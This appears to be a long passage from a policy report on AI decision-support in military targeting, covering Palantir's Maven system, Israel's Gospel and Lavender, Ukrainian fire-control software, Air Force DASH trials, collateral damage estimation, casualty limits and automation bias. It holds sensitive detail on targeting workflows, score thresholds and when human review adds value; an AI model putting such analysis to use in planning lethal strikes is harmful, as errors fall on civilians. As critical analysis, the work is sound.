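The formula is also flawed because multiplication lets a high value make up for weak identification. Under the first aim, the command post leads the list despite a 40% chance that it is something else. Every target is supposed to be positively identified, however valuable it is. A designer can enforce this by removing anything whose probability of correct identification is below a set minimum before the ranking starts, but an officer couldn't tell from the finished list whether the designer had done so.

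To match weapons to targets, the program needs a quantity to minimise, such as time or damage. A rocket battery might hit the truck in three minutes but damage a farmhouse, while an aircraft with a small guided bomb would do less damage but take twenty minutes to arrive. The program ranks the battery first if it is set to save time and the aircraft first if it is set to limit damage. It also has to account for the whole target list, since sending the nearest aircraft to the truck may leave nothing for the ammunition store. Computers are far better than people at comparing thousands of such combinations.

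A *course of action* arranges the parts of an attack into a sequence that a force could carry out. A bomber may have several possible approaches, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, jamming or attacks on air defences. The human input is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of what the operation should achieve, which somebody must translate into terms the software can score. American air planners normally plan each day's flights over a 72-hour cycle. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, thinks decision-support software could shorten this cycle. It finds that the main obstacle is getting the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

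### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, combines the output of Project Maven's video software with other data. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and now uses considerably more. Possible targets appear in yellow boxes on live video. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a target, compares the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result.

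Cukor, Project Maven's founder, said that before such tools, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, a system that did all the gathering would make the work about 33 times faster without shortening the analysis. This is the best argument for the system, but it holds only if commanders don't use the saved time to list more targets.

The software has since moved further into analysis with the help of language models, in practice Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the imagery agency NGA, told Manson that such models can find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Speed is plainly useful for counting trucks,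 but its value is harder to judge when interpreting an enemy's intentions, because a wrong interpretation can be as fluent as a right one.

The most quoted evidence for Maven comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an American army headquarters that deploys at short notice. The corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which staff found, identified, prioritised and assigned targets, and units eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled fleeting targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which drew on more than 2,000 staff.

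There are reasons to think the true saving in staff is much smaller than a hundredfold, though even a much smaller saving would be enormous. Probasco studied how the army developed the system, and the study gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell. In an exercise, nobody on the ground is shooting back or trying to protect a family from a mistaken strike. The comparison may also count different things, since the 2,000 seem to include people who supported the 2003 cell, while the 20 leave out the staff of at least 21 companies that worked on the software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the same study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but the study compares staff numbers.

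Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, now retired, led the work at the corps and has given a more modest figure for a broader task. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Economist, he said that staff using Maven could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, and that the system had improved since.

Army leaders wanted to do much more than match 2003. Their goal was 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. A cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, assuming nobody took a break or checked a colleague's decision.

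### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that they had struck more than 13,000 within 38 days, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the period as a month. The daily average was between about 340 and 430, consistent with an estimate in Al-Monitor (2026) that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

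The pace fell by more than half after the opening day, when the targets had been prepared long in advance. The number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft, crews and bombs were available, so the 13,000 figure doesn't measure a machine's output. Al-Monitor's report presents Maven's central role as an assumption, and both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell its reporters how the system had performed.

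Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in March that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but he did not specify which ones. He also said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, gave a more specific example, saying that warnings that used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now take two or three seconds. Faster warnings clearly help protect aircrews, but they have little to do with choosing targets.

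By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". But in late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the targeting systems don't address whether more strikes bring strategic success. The software can work through all three targets in the ranking table very quickly, but people have to decide whether destroying them would end the rocket fire, let alone the war.

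A staff that has run out of targets can stop, wait for new intelligence, or widen its definition of a target. Only widening the definition refills the list immediately. No published evidence shows that American commanders did this in Iran, but Israeli intelligence officers have described something similar in Gaza.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Israel had used AI to recommend targets for years before the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Its Gospel system mainly recommends buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the 11-day war of May 2021, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. Its Lavender system recommends people as targets. Most of what the public knows about how Israel used Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence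 officers for an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024.

According to those officers, Lavender trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

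The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting supports part of each account. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a December 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post, conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. That conclusion appears, cautiously worded, in a footnote to a study of American cadets. Both descriptions may also be accurate for different units or weeks, since one officer could have spent 20 seconds on a name in October and another half an hour in December.

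At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the review would take about nine years. The Israeli military attacked only some of the people on the list, and many officers shared the work, but to review every name carefully, it would have needed a large staff or a short list.

There is less disagreement over who accepted the errors. In Abraham's account, the army approved the lists knowing that about one name in ten was wrong, and in Kahn and colleagues' account, commanders set the minimum confidence they would accept. In both accounts, people chose the error rate, and a longer review by junior officers wouldn't have changed the score at which a name reached them. The military's denial covers what kind of system Lavender was, but not what score or other standard commanders applied.

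The 90% figure also depends on the definition of a militant. Abraham's sources said the training data had included some civil defence workers, and that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. If checkers used the same broad definition, they would have counted those people as correct. The share of names that were wrong under the laws of war could then have been well above 10%. One officer said the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when too few people scored high enough, because superiors kept demanding more targets.

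To settle the matter, an inquiry would need records of the threshold on each date, who approved it, and how long officers kept each file open. Software of this kind could log all three automatically, but the Israeli military hasn't published such logs, if they exist.

### Ukraine's target-management software

Ukraine, by contrast, built its systems when its army was short of shells and needed to connect thousands of drones and observers with whatever gun was in range. Kahn and colleagues name Delta, GisArta and Kropyva as programs that combine sensor data and offer recommendations. Delta is a shared map of friendly and enemy positions. GisArta passes a reported target to artillery units that can reach it, and gunners use Kropyva on tablets for maps and firing calculations. The observer usually sees the target directly, so these systems save time mainly in communicating and in matching targets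 to guns.

Ukraine is also unusually open about how it ranks targets. Its drone units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment, and officials adjust how many points each type of target earns. In 2025 they raised the reward for hitting infantry. After such a change, a crew that can see both a truck and a group of soldiers may choose a different target, even though its orders are the same.

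### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Wars rarely allow a comparison between people working with and without the software. One of the few public series of trials is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, software teams have about two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools for *battle managers*, the staff who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. The teams then test the tools in a simulated war.

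DASH-1, held in spring 2025, dealt with what a force could do about an object it had detected. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the task as finding which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable". Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that staff using the tools decided about seven times faster. Later trials produced more detailed figures.

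| Trial and task | People alone | Machines alone | People with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025: matching weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds; about 70% valid for one tool | Faster than people alone; no percentage given |
| DASH-3, September 2025: courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool | No percentage given |
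| MASH, May 2026: three functions in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | No figures given | Five or six tasks in the same time |

The DASH-2 figures for people and machines working alone come from Major General Robert Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses them to calculate a 400-fold advantage per option for the machines. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, gives different official figures: the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been describing different runs or different parts of the process. Nobody has explained the gap, so it is safer to conclude only that the machines were much faster.

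Henley and Claude also differed in tone about the quality of the software's output. In the official release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley said the software was about as accurate as people. Claude told reporters that some options weren't fully workable and, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, gave the example of a tool that might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. This kind of mistake is harder to catch than an absurd one, since the weapon would be a sensible choice on a clear day. One missing rule can also spoil many recommendations. For one company, a single correction would have raised the valid share from about 70% to more than 90%.

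DASH-3 produced the most striking result, with 97% for the best tool against 48% for typical human performance, as Ohlund announced in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The release doesn't give a percentage for the other tools. Ohlund explained further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' training, including space and electronic warfare, and gave people and machines about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the software retained everything. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the spreadsheets and reworked the text beforehand.

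Those caveats limit the result but don't invalidate it. Staff in a real war will also be tired, face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, so a tool that always has a missile's range at hand would be valuable. But somebody would have to prepare real data as carefully as that company prepared the briefing, and CSET's finding about slides and spreadsheets suggests that would take a lot of work.

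Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If software performed each of the 13 with 97% reliability and nobody corrected its errors, about 67% of the plans would be free of error. The MASH trial of May 2026 moved towards automating more of these steps by linking tools that identified objects, matched capabilities to them and generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that a task which had taken 50 minutes to an hour took a fifth or a sixth of that with the tool, which works out to roughly 8 to 12 minutes. The earlier tools produced their options in seconds, so people probably spent most of those minutes reading, checking and choosing.

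Comparing the machine alone with the human-machine team matters most for deciding how to divide the work. DASH-3 could have shown whether people raised the machine's 97% by catching errors or lowered it by replacing good options with worse ones, but the published results don't include a score for the team. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

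Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during a further trial in July 2026, but gives no speeds or percentages. Ohlund said the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems make the trials more realistic, but they also make it much harder to score whether a plan is "workable", because two experienced officers may disagree about which plan is better.

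### Software settings and the final approval

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read all 300 for one problem. Because nobody would do that, the tools ranked the solutions, and people looked at the top of the list. The battle manager still made the final choice, but whoever wrote the ranking rule had determined which few options the battle manager would see.

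A threshold can have an even larger effect. Suppose software lists 5,000 people who score above 90, and 5% of them, or 250, are not militants. The list runs short, so a commander lowers the threshold to 80, which adds 10,000 people, 25% of whom are not militants. The list now contains 2,750 mistakes. The officers who approve individual names would have to catch 91% of them to get back to 250. In the experiment with the hidden hostile ship, participants rejected only 29% of the aid's wrong answers. At that rate, about 1,950 mistakes would remain.

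Even if the officers approving those names are all conscientious, each sees one file at a time, and the file may not show that the same person would have been off the list a day earlier. An approver can reject a name but cannot restore the old threshold or consider targets that the software ranked too low to display. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the term "decision support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, when in some cases the software appears to diminish it.

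Defenders of these systems can reply that settings are human decisions too, and often better ones than individual approvals. Staff can choose settings without time pressure, test them on old cases and apply them equally to everyone, whereas a tired officer may approve a target that the same officer would have rejected when rested. A commentary in The Jerusalem Post similarly describes commanders defining the mission, the rules of engagement, the conditions for aborting and the required confidence for autonomous systems at the front, which then carry out the commanders' intent.

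That is a reasonable ideal, but it requires the commander to know what the settings are. Some come from engineers or the manufacturer's defaults, and some change during use. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather shifted, and its developers quickly improved it. Such software should develop this way, but it means that an officer who learned in spring how far to trust the yellow boxes may be looking at a different model's output by summer.

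Suppliers also set conditions on how their systems are used, long before any strike. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In 2026, the Pentagon demanded that the company allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

Target lists also depend on which safeguards militaries request when they buy AI tools. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm, and so don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. A system that only copies existing procedures can repeat those mistakes faster. A military could require the software to hold back any building whose record is more than a year old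 until somebody has looked at a recent picture. Staff reportedly ignored alerts before the Minab strike, but they would have found it harder to ignore a setting that kept the school off the list.

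## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Suppose the staff have ranked the truck near the top of their list and chosen a small guided bomb for it. The drone now finds the truck in a farmyard, ten metres from a farmhouse. The truck is still a lawful target, but the commander must decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

Some of the commander's questions are factual, such as how far the bomb's fragments fly, how strong the farmhouse walls are and how many people sleep there. Staff can estimate these, well or badly. But even after the strike, nobody can measure how much stopping one launcher matters, or whether it is worth the lives of the people in the farmhouse.

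### How staff estimate the harm

The American method appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a classified version has since replaced. The method has five levels of analysis. Analysts stop at the first level where the risk falls below a set threshold, and they estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth.

The analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified the target but doesn't repeat the identification, so any mistake in it carries over into the collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If the truck belongs to a farmer carrying potatoes, the strike will kill a civilian even if the estimate for the farmhouse is accurate.

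Next, the analyst draws a circle around the target. Its radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with two errors: how far the bomb may land from its aiming point, and how far the target may be from its recorded position. The tables give each error as the distance that covers 90% of cases. If those distances are 6 and 8 metres, the combined error is √(6² + 8²), or 10 metres, and roughly one bomb in ten will land further than that from the target.

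People outside the circle aren't necessarily safe. At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance of serious wounds for an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground. On flat ground, the effects can reach much further than the tables indicate.

The analyst then marks every building inside the circle, usually on a satellite or aerial image. If the image is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk, because a barn may have become a shelter since the image was taken.

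If buildings are inside the circle, the staff look for a less harmful way to attack. A delayed fuse lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, so the ground absorbs most of the fragments, but the explosion throws up debris. A shell that bursts in the air damages buildings less but harms people outdoors more. The better choice depends on where people are, and at the fourth level the method assumes that they are indoors.

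If the farmhouse is still at risk, the analyst estimates how many people are inside. Tables list the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet for each type of building and time of day, and a casualty factor accounts for the weapon used. These densities can be badly wrong in a war, when some families flee and others take in relatives. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in Iraq in 2003 and later advised the Dutch group PAX, told Defense Daily that the staff had used historical census figures.

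The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, passers-by nobody could foresee, and secondary explosions. Omitting secondary explosions matters a great deal when the target is a truck full of rockets.

### An estimate of three deaths

Suppose the bomb would kill half the people in the farmhouse, and the staff have three possibilities in mind for who is there.

| People in the farmhouse | Chance | Deaths |
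|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the family has fled | 50% | 0 |
| A family of four | 30% | 2 |
| The family and 20 relatives from a shelled town | 20% | 12 |

Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of killing no civilians, a 30% chance of killing 2, and a 20% chance of killing 12. The average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or 3 deaths. An officer who reports only "3" has calculated correctly, but none of the three outcomes is 3 deaths, and the report omits both the most likely outcome, no deaths, and the one-in-five chance of 12.

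If there is also a 10% chance that the truck's rockets explode and kill everyone in the house, the average rises only to 3.3, but the worst case doubles to 24. A commander who sees only the average would hardly notice the added risk.

Most of this range comes from not knowing who is in the farmhouse, so watching the house for an evening might narrow it a lot, while a better model of the blast wouldn't help much. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts never to present a fifth-level estimate as a precise "casualty count", but software that displays a single figure beside each target makes it easy for commanders to read the estimate that way.

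Software may be more useful for harm that spreads beyond the blast. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes civilian programs that model how a power cut affects water supply, transport and health care. A military planner could use similar models before bombing a substation. Legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon, who wrote the post, argues that such tools leave the legal rule unchanged but alter what planners can foresee. If so, a commander whose software predicted that a hospital would lose its water could no longer call the loss unforeseeable. The models can also be misleading if they lack data on, say, the hospital's backup pump.

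### Checking estimates against what happened

Estimates of civilian harm improve when people compare them with results. A 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, found that the American process had "never been calibrated with real world data", Defense Daily reported. Lewis pointed out that calibration could also help commanders, since it might show that some estimates were too high and had needlessly prevented strikes.

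A Pentagon spokesman later said it was generally impractical to isolate one estimation tool's effect on civilian casualties, because so many other things influence them. That is a fair answer about a tool's overall effect, but it doesn't explain why the military couldn't compare predicted deaths with actual ones. Garlasco said this was because American forces had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015, so they seldom had an actual death count to compare.

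A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how large the gap between expected and actual civilian harm can be. An American aircraft bombed two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days. The staff didn't make even an informal estimate of civilian harm, because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were likely to be inside.

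The general who approved the strike didn't know about the civilians, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused had he known. He may have weighed harm against advantage reasonably on the facts he had. The disaster came from a wrong headcount and from a secondary explosion that the formal method wouldn't have included.

### Whether a machine can do the weighing

Staff can estimate part of the military advantage, such as how many rockets the launcher would fire tomorrow. But a launcher that is shelling a city may justify more risk to the farmhouse than the same launcher on a front where the fighting has almost ended.

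No treaty defines "excessive" civilian harm. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, quotes the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who likened military advantage and civilian casualties to apples and oranges and called comparing them "an art, not science". The law relies instead on what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith with the information available. The French forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise treats the damage estimate as an aid to the decision.

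Many lawyers conclude that nobody can delegate this judgement to a machine. A program that weighed civilian lives against launchers would need a fixed ratio between them, and whoever set the ratio would be deciding cases they had never seen. A commander can also consider facts that no designer anticipated, such as a truce due to start in an hour. Somebody must also be accountable for the decision. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, the Red Cross legal adviser Wen Zhou (2024) worries that even advisory software may erode people's ability to exercise judgement.

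The usual reply is that the commander can weigh the harm against the advantage in advance. An order might allow a weapon to attack launchers of one type until midnight, provided no building stands within 200 metres. The machine then only has to measure the distance, which it can do better than a person.

Vestner describes a more ambitious approach, a computational model that gives numerical weights to civilian harm and military advantage, accounts for probabilities and compares the results. Because AI needs such numbers, Vestner expects the law to become more definite as allies share their systems and thresholds, although some states may prefer to keep it vague.

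Like verifying targets before launch, setting limits in advance works best where there are few civilians. The military advantage must also be unlikely to change quickly, but in the farmyard it could. By ten in the evening the launcher may have fired its last rocket and broken down, which would greatly reduce the advantage of destroying it, yet the order still permits the strike until midnight.

The machine's limits are safer if they can only stop an attack. The weapon turns away if a bus pulls into the farmyard, but a person still decides whether to attack a target that passes every test. A weapon beyond radio contact can't refer that decision to a person, so its limits have to be strict enough to allow for changes that nobody foresaw.

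The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, so a soldier may let an enemy go. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that autonomous weapons would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows. They regard the freedom to refrain as part of human dignity, and their objection would hold even if machines followed the law better than soldiers do.

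A commander can meet some of this objection by setting limits well below the legal maximum. But nobody can list every reason for mercy beforehand, and a machine will attack unless one of the listed reasons applies. Soldiers who are free to show mercy can also use their discretion to do more harm than the law permits. The legal argument doesn't settle the moral question of whether soldiers should keep that discretion if machines would kill fewer civilians.

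### Preset casualty limits

American forces have already set limits in advance for human commanders. If a strike was expected to cause more civilian casualties than a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the commander had to ask a superior for permission.

Retired Colonel Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, traces these limits to 7 October 2001. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency.

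A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths replaces part of a case-by-case judgement with one number that applies to many targets. If software has estimated the harm for 1,000 targets, and 150 of the estimates fall between 6 and 15 deaths, raising the limit from 5 to 15 lets the local commander approve all 150, although nothing has changed at those sites. Raising the limit resembles lowering the score at which Lavender put a name on a list.

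Whether a strike falls within the limit also depends on how staff summarise the estimate. With a limit of five civilian deaths, the farmhouse strike passes because its average is three. It would fail if the rule forbade any strike with more than a 10% chance of killing over five civilians.

Critics worry that staff will check a strike against the limit on expected civilian deaths instead of weighing those deaths against the military advantage. Legally, a strike expected to kill 4 civilians can be excessive if the target is trivial, and one expected to kill 8 can be lawful if the target is important enough. A limit of 5 doesn't account for that difference unless commanders set separate limits for each kind of target, as they sometimes did. A limit can also weaken the duty to take precautions, because staff whose estimate is already below it have less reason to look for a smaller bomb that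 would reduce expected deaths from 3 to 1.

Gersten's account supports the critics, since he says the numbers were partly meant to settle arguments with lawyers. Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, trace the problem to the law itself, arguing that proportionality has grown from a limited space for discretion into a much broader search for compromise. If lawyers already weigh harms against benefits, software that calculates both will seem a natural next step.

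Some advocates for protecting civilians defend limits. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that limits force people to discuss, before a military campaign begins, what harm is acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians, though the article gives no figures. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

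The limit may have been weaker in practice than either side assumed. Gersten recalled asking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for permission to exceed it, and said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. This is one officer's recollection, and the number is probably not literal. But if superiors nearly always agreed, the limit mainly made commanders pause and call for permission.

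The Pentagon dropped limits on expected civilian casualties from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were not "effective or useful". Such a limit is easier to defend if exceeding it triggers a review but staying below it doesn't by itself authorize a strike. Even then, the limit depends on the casualty estimate. A limit of zero wouldn't have stopped the Mosul strike, because the staff expected few civilians or none.

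### Many lawful strikes

A proportionality assessment covers one attack at a time. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) looks at the combined effect of many attacks and, drawing on work with Shany, argues that fast target generation can erode restraint even if every strike is lawful.

Armies have never attacked everything the law allows, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they can't find enough targets. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If each strike killed one civilian on average, civilian deaths could rise from 100 to about 18,000 a year, even if no single strike was disproportionate.

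Proportionality should slow this growth somewhat. A force that can find only two targets a week will probably choose important ones. As its list grows, the force will reach less valuable targets, which justify less civilian harm. But many minor targets can still pass the test individually, and the rule doesn't require the force to add up the total damage to a city.

Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* cites reports that mass target generation in Gaza increased civilian harm partly because the systems were inaccurate. Better accuracy would reduce that harm, but it wouldn't answer Shereshevsky's argument, because Shereshevsky assumes that the targets are correct.

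Shereshevsky and Shany suggest a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define, and that the rule could encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.

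The threshold would also bring back a fixed number, with all the weaknesses of the estimate it relies on, though it would be used to forbid strikes rather than approve them. Deciding which strikes the rule covers is harder. The rule would cover nearly all strikes by a force that runs its whole targeting process through software, and a force that wanted to avoid the rule could claim that an analyst had found the target first.

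The main objection is that a force determined to destroy a city may do so without such a system. Allied bombers, for example, devastated Hamburg in 1943 without software to find targets. Shereshevsky treats the objection as an open question, especially for urban wars between bitter enemies, and describes the argument as theoretical.

Whether faster target generation leads to more strikes depends largely on whether an army is short of targets or weapons. When Ukraine's gunners were short of shells, a longer target list couldn't have increased the number they fired. An air force with plenty of bombs and few targets left could carry out more strikes if it generated targets faster. To test this argument, researchers would need daily records of how many approved targets were waiting and how many weapons were available to attack them.

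## Accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation

Suppose the software now recommends attacking the truck before it leaves the farmyard, using a small guided bomb. An officer reads the recommendation and approves or rejects it. Admiral Cooper said people would continue to make this final decision.

The officer can make two kinds of mistake. *Automation bias* is following a machine's output when available evidence shows it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have given a better result. The same officer can make both mistakes in one shift, for example by approving a farm truck as a target and later rejecting a real launcher.

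The Patriot crew that fired at a Tornado because of a symbol on a screen is a common example of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion because, they say, its Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner. But Aegis left the crew to judge the aircraft's type, so their error was misreading data, not overruling a recommendation.

### What a human check adds

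Suppose the software recommends 100 attacks and has identified 90 of the targets correctly. A reviewer rejects 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations, but also 18 of the 90 right ones.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Right targets approved | 90 | 72 |
| Right targets rejected | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong targets rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 78 |

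The reviewer lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 78% but also reduces wrong approvals from 10 to 4. Each wrong approval might involve a civilian vehicle, such as a farmer's truck.

Let F be the harm of attacking a wrong target and M the harm of rejecting a right one. The total harm is 10F without review and 4F + 18M with it. Review therefore reduces the harm if 6F is greater than 18M, that is, if a wrong attack is more than three times as bad as a missed target. The commander who rated hitting a farm truck at 1,000 and letting a launcher go at 100 should keep the reviewer, who cuts the total from 10,000 to 5,800. A ship's captain facing incoming missiles might not want this reviewer, because one wrongly rejected target could sink the ship.

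The value of review also depends on how often the software is right. In the next table, the reviewer still rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones.

| Share of recommendations that are right | Right ones rejected for each wrong one caught |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 99% | 33 |

When 99% of the machine's recommendations are right, a commander who thinks a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a missed target would do better without this reviewer. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but now has very few mistakes to catch and many right recommendations that they might wrongly reject.

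Rejection does less harm if it isn't final. Giving a rejected truck another drone pass, for example, is a third option like the "unknown" label, and it might reduce the harm of a wrong rejection from 100 to 20. A wrong attack would then be 50 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and the review would be worthwhile even with the 99% software.

A commander should also compare the reviewer's results with those of a stricter software setting. If, for example, dropping the 24 lowest-scoring recommendations would remove 8 wrong ones and 16 right ones, the stricter setting would do better than the reviewer on both counts and take no staff time. A human check adds most when the reviewer has information the software lacks, for instance that farmers in this valley carry irrigation pipes in spring.

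### Three minutes for each recommendation

If the software produces 80 recommendations an hour and four reviewers share them equally, each reviewer has three minutes per recommendation. In that time, a reviewer can read a short file and look at an image, but probably can't find out where each piece of information came from or ask another unit what it has seen.

Averages also hide surges. If 40 of the 80 recommendations arrive within ten minutes, the same four people have one minute for each.

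IAPS's policy paper *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that these systems' recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure. Suppose 80 recommendations arrive each hour and a proper check takes 12 minutes. Four reviewers can check 20 an hour, so the other 60 must wait, go ahead unchecked or get only a quick look. If they wait, the queue reaches 720 after a 12-hour shift.

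Staff can use the time better by dividing it unequally among targets. The four reviewers have 240 minutes between them each hour. If they spend one minute on each of 60 isolated targets, they have nine minutes for each of the 20 that are close to houses. This works only if the software or the staff can tell which targets are close to houses, and one record treated the school in Minab as part of a military base.

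### Following wrong advice

The reviewer in the example rejects 60% of wrong recommendations. Experiments give some idea of how often real people do so. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested how 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice on telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to recognise an enemy aircraft by its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.

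In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, and people seldom change an answer that an adviser has confirmed. So participants probably changed their answers in nearly half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

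People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know.

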